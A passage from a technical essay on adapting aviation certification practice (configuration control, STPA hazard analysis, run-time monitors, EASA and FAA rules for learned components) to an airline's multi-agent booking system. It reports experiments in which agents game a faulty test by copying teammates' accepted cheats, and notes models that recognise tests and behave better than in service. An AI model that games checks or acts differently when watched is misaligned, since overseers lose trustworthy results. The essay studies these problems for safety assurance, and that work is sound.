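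The credit applies only to known versions in known conditions. Changing an accepted part requires the usual change impact analysis, and the companies involved must agree on how to report changes to each other. The applicant must also show that an authorised platform suits the particular aircraft, because it may not. EASA's *Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) rejects the standard's letter of acceptance for a part, because EASA approves parts only as equipment under a formal authorisation or as part of an aircraft.

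Developers can easily partition agents by running them on separate servers, but the FAA's draft makes an exception for functional coupling between applications. Agents are coupled this way whenever one reads what another wrote. A new triage agent can't access the seat-booking agent's memory, but its hand-offs can still lead the booking agent to choose different seats. Agent systems are therefore not composable in the aviation sense, and adding one agent can invalidate test results for another.

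### Tools, partners and memory that change in service

The airline could record the version of each agent's prompt, tools, model and orchestration code, as an aircraft maker records part numbers. It would also have to record each agent's memory and partners.

Tools can change because many agents now get them from other companies' servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing and calling tools. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July release. The model reads the server's description of each tool, so anyone who edits a description changes the agent's prompt.

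The July version lets clients subscribe to notices of changed tools and requires servers to state how long a client may reuse its copy of the tool list. Both features help the client stay up to date, whereas configuration control would keep the client on the tested list. A developer can enforce configuration control by storing the approved list and having the orchestration code refuse any tool whose description has changed. Model Context Protocol now also recommends that servers return tools in a fixed order, which makes the lists easy to compare. This check does not detect a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same.

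The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent find and use other agents. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its identity, skills, address and login method. According to the A2A Project, other agents read the card to judge whether the agent suits a task. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the protocol treats a partner's model, tools, memory and plans as hidden. Software can detect that a partner uses an incompatible version of the protocol, but not that the partner has switched to another model.

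So far, few agents seem to find partners this way on the public internet. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 20,185 hosts that offer programming interfaces and found cards from 65 providers. Lane reports that only 10 cards passed every check, but that count may be too low because the checker marked down cards for using the "supportedInterfaces" field, which Ghumare describes as correct in version 1.0. For now, most companies could still list every outside agent they use.

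An agent's memory can change its behavior even when no outside party changes anything. Huo and colleagues describe methods that turn records of past runs into routines the agent can reuse. These improve accuracy, but an agent tested in January is then working from different instructions in June. Suppose the seat-booking agent waives a fee once, with a supervisor's approval, and stores the lesson "waive the fee when a flight is late", which omits the need for approval. The airline should freeze the memory between releases, or review and test each addition as it would a change to the prompt.

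### When a supplier changes the model

Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites Google's auto-updated names, which always point to the latest stable version, and DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", which has referred to several models in turn. A customer can often choose a dated version instead, but the supplier may still change the software and hardware that run it, or store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Only one of the seven hosting companies in the paper's sample disclosed the precision it used.

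Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect such changes. Their software sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. It averages these over several requests, because they vary with server load, and tests whether the averages differ from earlier ones by more than chance. An hourly check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in experiments on small open models the method could detect a single step of further training.

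In one study, researchers monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months. Models changed about 2.2 times a year on average at the hosting company Fireworks and about 0.8 times at Chutes, another host. The method does not distinguish a new model from new server software, and it can't show whether the change matters. It also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned.

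A change in the supplier's software can affect a model's behavior even if the weights stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model that, at a low effort setting, reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none of the later runs, although its identifier stayed the same. One of the biases under study halved while a related one did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

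Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* documents a larger case. In March and April 2026, three changes made the company's programming agent worse:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium.
- A fault repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- A new line in the standing instructions limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Together with other prompt changes, this made the agent's code worse.

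Code reviews, automated tests and internal use did not catch the fault. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the length limit, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the problems at first, and fixed the last of them on April 20. Developers who used the company's agent kit were exposed to the problems, but those who called the models directly were not. The FAA's draft would treat a default setting like the one Anthropic lowered as configuration data, which needs the same control as program code.

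*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes compatibility gates, which are automatic checks that keep a new model out of service until it has passed the customer's own tests. This restores much of configuration control, provided the supplier keeps the old version running long enough for the tests. To find the requests that need a closer look, *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions choose different outcomes:

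D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. Because agents vary between runs, D can be above zero even when nothing has changed. If an agent passes a request to a person 10% of the time, two runs will differ on that choice 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Testers should therefore compare the old version with itself first. They also need to score the answers, because D does not detect when a wrong answer replaces a right one.

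### Testing combinations of suppliers

Suppose the airline's system grows to six roles: triage, question-answering, seat-booking, refunds, translation and fraud checks. If five suppliers offer an agent for each role, the airline could build 5^6 = 15,625 different systems. It can't test them all thoroughly, but it can cover every pair of agents from different roles with 25 systems.

To choose the systems, number the suppliers 0 to 4. For each of the 25 possible choices of two numbers a and b, assign these suppliers to the six roles, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5:

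a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

For example, a = 1 and b = 2 gives suppliers 1, 2, 3, 0, 2 and 4. The suppliers in any two roles determine a and b, so every pair appears in exactly one system. No smaller set would cover all the pairs, because there are 375 (15 pairs of roles with 25 combinations of suppliers each) and each system contains only 15.

Pairwise testing works well for conventional software because most faults involve few factors. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST examined failure reports from several kinds of software and found that one or two settings triggered most failures, and that none needed more than six. If a failure requires a particular combination of three suppliers, the 25 systems will probably miss it, because they contain only 500 of the 2,500 possible triples. Covering every triple takes 125 systems.

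The method also assumes that each supplier's part has fixed behavior, so that one test of a pair is enough. For agents, each system needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, or 75,000 runs for all 25 systems. If a supplier changes the model behind its agent for one role, the results for five of the 25 systems are out of date. If agents find partners through A2A, the airline may not have a complete list of suppliers from which to build the systems.

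### How partners change an agent's behaviour

An agent's behaviour may also depend on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was given a programming task with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions told agents to report the problem if they couldn't finish, and forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Vaid counted agents that wrote such code as cheating.

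In the main experiments, which used a single OpenAI model, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the teammate's effect, because the team instructions also included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that statement and no teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Another experiment isolates the teammate's effect better. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the same model, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in another OpenAI model. These effects are still very large, and neither the model nor the rule against cheating changed.

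Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Susceptibility therefore differs between models, and the airline can test for it. But the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Some effects involved more than two parts. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the record did not label the earlier cheat, but 82% cheated if the automatic check had accepted it. The outcome depended on the cheating agent, the honest agent, the check and the agent under test, so pairwise testing could easily miss this effect.

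Rejecting bad work did not stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, possibly because they found a method there that worked. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might help, though Vaid has not tested this.

Cheating can also carry over to later tasks. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is another reason to filter the conversation history in a hand-off.

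These rates do not show how often cheating would spread in service. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The spread also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Even so, the experiments show that a test with well-behaved partners can miss most of an agent's bad behaviour. Testers should include partners that cheat, make mistakes and pass on false information.

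### Open composition in conventional engineering

Engineers already build safe systems from parts that are first connected in service. For example, a farmer can attach one company's baler to another company's tractor and let the baler control the tractor's speed. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed conditional safety certificates for such cases. A certificate is much like an assume-guarantee contract, and safety engineers check it during development. When someone connects the machines, software compares each machine's demands with the other's guarantees and allows only the functions that both certificates support. If the tractor can't guarantee that it will limit its acceleration, the farmer has to control the speed.

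Hospitals have a similar need. A patient with a pain-relief pump can press a button for more opioid, but too much can stop the patient's breathing. A separate monitor measures blood oxygen, and a supervising program can stop the pump when the level falls. The 2009 standard ASTM F2761 describes a general architecture for connecting devices from different makers in this way. In one published design, each signal from the program lets the pump run for only a short time, so the pump stops if the network fails.

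These examples answer part of the objection that composition must be fixed. Nobody has to test every tractor with every baler. But the method asks a lot of each partner:

- It must identify itself and its version in a way that others can verify.
- It must state its guarantees in terms that both sides define identically, such as a maximum acceleration or the longest delay between readings.
- Someone must have checked those guarantees beforehand, and the part must not have changed since.
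- Software must be able to check the remaining conditions during operation and switch to a safe state if one fails.

An Agent Card meets few of these demands. It gives an identity and a version number chosen by the partner, and it describes the partner's skills in prose, with sample requests. It contains no verified guarantees, and the partner can change its model without changing the card.

The airline could still use conditional certificates for some purposes. Suppose a travel company's agent asks the seat-booking agent to move a traveller. Code can check the company's signature, the booking number and a recorded click from the traveller before it allows the change. If any of these is missing, the seat-booking agent may answer questions but not change seats. Such checks cannot confirm that the travel company's agent understood what the traveller wanted. A certificate could include a measured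 rate of such misunderstandings, but the rate would apply only to the requests and model version used in the tests.

### Testing with held-out partners

Where partners can't offer guarantees, testers can measure how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners. They divide the available partners into two groups, use one during development, and keep the other for the final test. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a benchmark published in 2021 for agents that learn by trial and error, does this by placing trained agents among others they didn't encounter in training. If an agent does well only with familiar partners, its developers have probably fitted it to those partners' behavior.

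If testers hold out 59 partners chosen at random from a population and the agent works with all of them, they can say with 95% confidence that it would work with more than 95% of that population. They also have to establish that the agent works with each partner. Suppose a partner is unsuitable if the agent fails on at least 1% of requests when paired with it. Testers then need 299 runs without a failure for each partner, and an unsuitable partner still has up to a one-in-twenty chance of passing. Allowing for this chance raises the number of partners to 62 and the total to about 18,500 runs.

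The claim holds only for partners like those in the sample. Sixty-two agents built on the same model may all behave alike, so testers should sample different models as well as different companies. If Vaid had used only Claude Opus 5.5, the experiments would have shown no copying. The claim also doesn't cover partners released after the test, or attackers who build an agent to exploit the agent being tested. Because the result is an average, the airline learns that few partners are likely to cause trouble, but not whether a particular partner is one of them.

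A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in service. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that this had become more common, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Conventional software can do the same. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Investigators could find that behaviour in the car's code, but a language model has no equivalent code to inspect. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real conversations and using realistic partners. They should also compare test results with samples from service, because a lower failure rate in testing may mean that the model is recognising the tests.

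### How much of the system can stay fixed

The airline's choices determine how far it can treat the system's composition as fixed. If it runs its own model, freezes the prompts, tools and memory, and names every partner, it can apply configuration control much as an aircraft maker does. If it uses a supplier's model, it can choose a dated version, test each replacement and monitor for unannounced changes, but its test results are valid only until the supplier changes something.

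The premise fails for partners that agents find at run time. Held-out testing can justify using them for tasks where an occasional failure is acceptable, but not letting an unknown agent influence an action that could injure someone, unless code or a person checks that action independently. For such actions, the airline should accept requests only from a fixed list of partners that it has tested together. When a partner's version changes, the airline should remove it from the list until it passes the tests again.

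## Practices that carry over, and how aviation treats learned components

An airline can suspend a partner until it passes its tests again without knowing how that partner works internally. Several other engineering practices also work without this knowledge. They never depended on repeatable outputs or a finite list of tasks, so they still work when either is missing.

Many ordinary tests also work on the parts of an agent system that are ordinary software. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided an application into three layers and asked which classical tests apply in each.

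| Layer | What it contains | Classical tests |
|---|---|---|
| System shell | Interfaces to other software, tool calls, retries and timeouts | Unit, interface, integration and performance tests apply directly |
| Prompt orchestration | Assembly of prompts, conversation state, hand-offs between agents | Tests of logic apply, but exact comparison, coverage and regression tests need new definitions |
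| Model | Weights, decoding, the service that runs the model | Statistical evaluation has to replace pass-or-fail checks |

Orchestration code spans the first two layers. In the airline's system, the code that runs the seat-update tool belongs to the shell, while the code that passes a conversation between agents belongs to the middle layer.

In the middle layer, a test can keep its purpose but needs a different rule for passing. Ma and colleagues describe a regression test for a model that writes code. The tester describes one function in 100 ways, such as "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order", and expects at least 95% of the resulting programs to work, whatever their style. This rule should include a margin of error, because after 95 successes in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The result also applies only to that function.

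Faults also cross layers. A formatting error in the shell may lead to a wrong prompt and then a bad answer, so testing each layer separately doesn't replace testing the whole system. Ma and colleagues also find that AI security research concentrates on the model, and that comparatively little of it covers the middle layer, which includes the hand-offs.

Their scheme covers only testing. A safety case also needs hazard analysis, protective mechanisms and records of what goes wrong, and these transfer to agents with fewer changes than most tests do.

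### Hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who co-wrote the study of the satellite software, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which interactions between parts cause harm, even though each part may work as specified. It has four steps. First, engineers name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what feedback each controller gets. Third, they identify when each command would be unsafe. Fourth, they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

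For the airline, one loss is people being hurt in a slow evacuation. A passenger seated in an emergency-exit row who cannot help is a hazard that could lead to that loss. In the control structure, customers make requests to the agents, the seat-booking agent sends commands to the seat-update tool, and the tool changes the booking. The command to examine is "assign this seat".

| STPA's question | Unsafe case |
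|---|---|
| Is it unsafe not to give the command? | The agent learns that a passenger in an exit row has broken a leg and does not move them |
| Is it unsafe to give it? | The agent assigns an exit-row seat to a passenger who cannot help |
| Is it unsafe too early, too late or out of order? | The agent assigns the seat before the passenger has confirmed that they can help |
| Is it unsafe if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | No case, because assigning a seat is a single step |

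The second row is the case of the passenger with his leg in plaster. It leads to a safety constraint: the tool must not assign an exit-row seat unless the passenger has confirmed, for that flight, that they can help in an evacuation. The last step looks for ways the unsafe assignment could still happen:

- The passenger mentioned the injury to another agent, and a filter removed that part of the conversation at the hand-off.
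- The seat-booking agent received the information but did not connect it with the seat.
- The agent did not know that the seat was in an exit row, because the tool takes only a seat number.
- The seat was safe when the agent assigned it, but the airline later changed the aircraft, and the same seat number is now beside an exit.
- The passenger ticked the confirmation without reading it.

In the first scenario, filtering the conversation at a hand-off keeps out hostile instructions and bad examples, but it can also remove a fact the next agent needs, so the airline should store such facts in a separate field. When the aircraft changes, no agent makes a mistake, so testing the agents would not reveal the problem. The airline has to repeat the exit-row check after every such change. Cabin crew normally look over the exit rows before departure, which gives some protection in all five cases.

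STPA works for agents because engineers don't have to predict what the model will do. When they ask whether a command is unsafe, they assume the controller might give it for any reason, which is a sensible assumption about a language model. Their list of possible causes is less dependable, since a model may choose a wrong seat for a reason nobody thought of. A constraint that the tool enforces works regardless of the cause.

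Regulators have kept hazard analysis for learned components. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning leaves the principles of safety assessment unchanged and asks only for additional guidance on applying them. Hazard analysis might also have helped the developers of the coffee-ordering agent. Their automatic judge had no scoring category for faulty orders, which a list of harmful outcomes would probably have included.

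### Permissions enforced in code

If the triage agent has no access to the seat-update tool, no message can make it change a seat. Instructions alone are less reliable. Some of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's agents tried to use forbidden tools, and a weaker agent in Xiao and colleagues' tests often ignored rules in its prompt.

The server that holds the bookings should also enforce the permissions. If only the orchestration code checks them, one bug there can disable the check, and developers often test that code poorly. The airline could give each session a credential that works only for the signed-in customer's booking. If an agent then requested a change to someone else's seat, the server would return an error, even if the orchestration code had let the request through.

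Permissions do not prevent misuse of a permitted tool. The seat-booking agent must be able to assign seats, so it can still assign the wrong one.

### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks behaviour in operation and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Developers don't need to know how often the model will propose an unsafe action, since the monitor checks every action before it takes effect. ContrAgent, which checks tool calls against contracts, stopped nearly all forbidden tasks with almost no loss of legitimate work.

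A monitor can enforce a rule only if it has the relevant facts and can determine from them whether the action is allowed. A refund limit meets both conditions because the payment records contain the amounts and code can add them up. When a customer cancels because a mother-in-law is ill, the monitor has the reason, but simple code cannot reliably determine whether the insurance covers it. The rule for an exit-row seat is easy to apply, but no record shows whether the passenger can open a heavy door. A confirmation form gives the monitor a record to check, although the monitor then depends on the passenger's honesty.

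Developers can use a second language model for checks that code cannot make, but they then have to measure that model's errors as well. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, such a judge also blocked most of the legitimate work.

Aviation researchers have built a much stronger monitor for a problem where they know every right answer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) covers two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One advises turns, and the other, VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents. A table gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid, but full-scale tables are too large for current aircraft computers. Even after being reduced about 180-fold, a version for drones takes more than 2 gigabytes, while one current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

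A neural network can store most of the table's information in less space, but with some errors. The researchers therefore compare the network with the table at every grid point and save the correct answer wherever they differ. A check module looks in this small table of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the data. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. Its output matched the original at every grid point.

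The guarantee covers only those points, and a real encounter can fall between them. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over whole regions, but only for two fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. Neither version tests whether the advice in the table is good, only whether the system matches it.

The airline has no such table for free-text requests, though it has one for the three cancellation conditions recorded in its database. Those conditions form only eight combinations, too few to need compression, so the airline can write the rule in code and leave the model out of the decision.

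A monitor that blocks an action also needs a safe alternative. Leaving a passenger in their current seat is usually safe, but blocking the second half of a seat swap may leave two passengers assigned to the same seat. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so aviation engineers use run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup when the main system approaches a limit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year US project, examined this approach along with contingency plans. It concludes that aviation still needs significant advances in assurance and certification before it can use machine learning safely in critical systems.

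### Change impact analysis

Engineers can analyse the impact of a change in any system whose parts they have recorded. If the system includes learned components, they usually need to retest more of it.

EASA's concept paper distinguishes four kinds of change to a learned component that it has already approved.

| Change | What the applicant has to redo | Comparable change to the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
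| New installation, such as another airport | Data for the new conditions and most tests of the model | The airline starts using the agent in another country |
| New function | Nearly everything | The seat-booking agent also starts issuing refunds |
| New development environment | Training and testing, with the existing data | The supplier retrains the model with new software |
| New operating platform | Implementation and testing on the new platform, without new training | The supplier moves the same weights to different servers |

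An airline that rents its model may be unable to tell the last two kinds of change apart, because tracking token probabilities shows only that something has changed. Unless the supplier explains the change, the airline has to assume it is the larger one and repeat its tests.

A changed prompt fits none of the four rows, although it is probably the most common change to an agent. Engineers can analyse one by listing the models that receive the changed text, then the models that receive their output. In the airline's system, customers can move between all three agents, so a new sentence in any prompt may affect all of them. The analysis still saves work wherever code separates the parts. For example, the sign-in page and the refund limit don't treat the models' output as instructions, so engineers don't have to verify them again after a change of wording.

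The retest also has to be broad, because Anthropic's first tests missed the harm done by one new line in its programming agent's instructions. An impact analysis can identify which agents to retest, but it can't show that the available tests are sensitive enough to detect such harm.

### Incident reporting

Incident reporting starts from failures that have already happened, so it can reveal hazards that nobody had listed. It also needs no assumptions about how the system works. But investigators need good records. In its concept paper, EASA asks for data recording both to monitor safety in service and to investigate accidents.

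For an agent, a useful record contains the full text each model received, the model's version, every tool request and its result, and the random seed if the supplier provides one. Without the full text, an investigator could not tell whether the seat-booking agent ignored the passenger's crutches or was never told about them. If the server's output is deterministic, the investigator could also replay the failure and test a fix.

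Anthropic's account of its programming agent is a good example of a published incident report. Other developers can use it to check their own agents for similar faults, much as airlines learn from each other's accidents.

Complaints alone are a poor way to learn about incidents. The passenger in plaster wanted more legroom and got it, so he has no reason to complain about an unsafe seat. The cabin crew are much more likely to notice the problem. They need an easy way to report it to the team that runs the agent, and that team needs to handle the report as a safety matter even though nobody was hurt.

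### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Certifiers dealt with learned components before agents. A person writes each line of conventional software and can trace it to a requirement, but training sets a neural network's weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Structural coverage does not help with neural networks either.

EASA's response is learning assurance, which the concept paper defines as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise to data outside its training set and tolerate small disturbances. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the data and the training rather than the code.

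Conventional development has the shape of a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then test their way back up. Learning assurance adds another V and so makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe work that falls into roughly five steps:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label data, check that the data represent that domain, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
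3. They train the model and verify it on data it has not seen, which completes the first V.
4. They turn the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
5. They integrate it with the rest of the system, check that its behaviour has not changed, and test the whole against the requirements.

Engineers usually train a model on powerful computers with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft, so the installed version may behave slightly differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can't detect this by checking hardware and software separately, and have to compare the models after integration. Likewise, if an agent gives repeatable answers on a private test server but variable ones on the shared server its customers use, engineers have to compare its behavior on the two servers to detect the difference.

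EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error rate for new data. A standard statistical bound for a finished model is

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test cases, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 cases and a 5% risk, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points, so an observed error rate of 1% supports a claim that the true rate is below about 2.2%. Like the rule of three, this bound applies only if the test cases come from the same mix as the cases in service.

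Learning assurance mainly replaces one of the five premises behind conventional testing, the measure of test adequacy, and keeps the other four. The network's weights don't change after approval, and engineers can make its arithmetic repeatable on known hardware. Its inputs and outputs are typically numbers or images in a fixed format. The operational design domain limits the task, and configuration control keeps the tested version in service. An agent system usually weakens all four premises. A company that follows the W-shaped process for an agent will get useful evidence, but less confidence than the process would provide for a small, frozen network.

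### The FAA's six characteristics and a cruise-level adviser

The FAA has focused more on the finished model than on how engineers produced it. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Applicants would set requirements for each characteristic and then show that the installed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics, and most have some counterpart for the seat-booking agent.

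| Characteristic | Meaning | For the seat-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Testers can compare the final seat with an answer key |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Testers can sample requests, but the domain has no clear edge |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | The failure rate on realistic requests |
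| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A confidence interval for the failure rate is the nearest equivalent |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Tests with reworded requests |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | No counterpart, because nobody can list all valid requests |

The FAA has also worked on a real case with Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker that employs one of Bezzecchi's co-authors. The case concerned the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. Collins used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Because the function only advises the pilot, it was classed at Level D, the lowest level with test objectives.

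Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The two then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle questions that its existing rules don't answer. The network was only a small part of a larger system, but the FAA did not treat this as a reason to relax the assurance requirements.

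The case shows that a neural network can satisfy a certifier within existing processes. But it was about as easy as such a case can be, because the task is narrow, a mistake does little harm, and the algorithm that the network replaced can supply expected answers for as many tests as engineers want. An agent that interprets free text has neither a narrow task nor an earlier algorithm to supply expected answers, though a company can choose to give it only low-risk work.

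### Limits on how critical a learned component may be

EASA's concept paper initially excludes learned components from the two strictest software levels, A and B. Components that learn from unlabelled data may go no higher than Level D. EASA set these limits because operators have little experience with the guidance and applicants do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. The paper also rules out assigning a lower level to an item inside the learned component.

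SAE International and EUROCAE's joint draft standard for the industry, ARP6983 / ED-324, has similar limits. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For airborne systems, it covers Levels C and D. Engineers first assess the hazards of the function, and they can't use the standard if the result is Level A or B. For air traffic systems on the ground, the draft goes one level further than EASA's 2024 concept paper would accept.

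The standard is late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A companion document with worked examples is due in June 2027. The FAA has also objected that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluating the installed model, so publication may not settle what American applicants must do.

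After seven years of committee work, aviation has no agreed standard for putting even a small, fixed neural network in charge of a function whose failure would be catastrophic, and a language-model agent that interprets prose would be a much harder case.

### How EASA's proposals treat generative models

EASA has two newer proposals, neither yet binding. It published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA, the notice responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to generative systems, reinforcement learning and knowledge-based technologies.

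The second is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released in June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement doesn't mention generative models. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, the paper explicitly includes large language models and would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance.

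If that account is right, EASA has moved from postponing language models to considering them for less critical uses. It is still exploring the subject. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed large language models among the emerging technologies it planned to discuss with industry that month.

### Evidence for a rented model

A booking agent isn't aircraft equipment, so a certifier would not apply these rules to it. They are still a useful checklist for an airline that rents a model it did not train.

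EASA's 2024 concept paper covers off-the-shelf models in two forms. Some need conversion before they can run on the target computer, while others come as software that the supplier has already verified on that computer. In both cases, the applicant receives the model. A hosted model fits neither description because it stays on the supplier's servers and the airline only exchanges text with it.

| Evidence | Can the airline supply it for a rented model? |
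|---|---|
| Requirements, and an analysis of whether the model suits them | Yes |
| Independent test data | Yes, from its own customers' requests |
| Error rates and sensitivity to rewording | Yes, for the version it tested |
| Records for investigations | Yes for messages and tool results, but not for the supplier's servers |
| Deactivation of unused functions | Partly, by withholding tools, although the model keeps its other abilities |
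| Version control | Only if the supplier keeps dated versions unchanged |
| Evidence about training | No, only the supplier has it |
| Evidence that the hosted model matches the trained one | No, only the supplier can compare them |

Under the concept paper, users of off-the-shelf models have to prepare a test set but are not expected to reconstruct the training data. For several objectives about training, they can rely on the supplier's documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, they have to meet those objectives themselves. The airline couldn't do that, because it can't examine the training software or repeat the training.

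The FAA's approach better suits an airline that rents its model, because the airline can measure precision, expected error and sensitivity without access to the model's internals. It still can't show that the data are complete.

An airline that needs more evidence could download a model's weights and run it on its own servers. It could then freeze the version, verify the conversion and keep complete records, but it would still depend on the developer for evidence about the training. Alternatively, if it buys enough to influence the supplier, it could contractually require documentation and notice of changes.

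The airline can also rely less on the model. EASA's conference paper proposes that an AI tool used by aviation organisations in their work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. By the same reasoning, the airline doesn't need evidence about the model's training to enforce the exit-row rule, because code checks every assignment against the passenger's confirmation. It would need that evidence wherever it acts on the model's reading of a request without checking the result. The supplier may not provide it, so the airline should limit unchecked decisions to cases where it can accept the failure rate it has measured.
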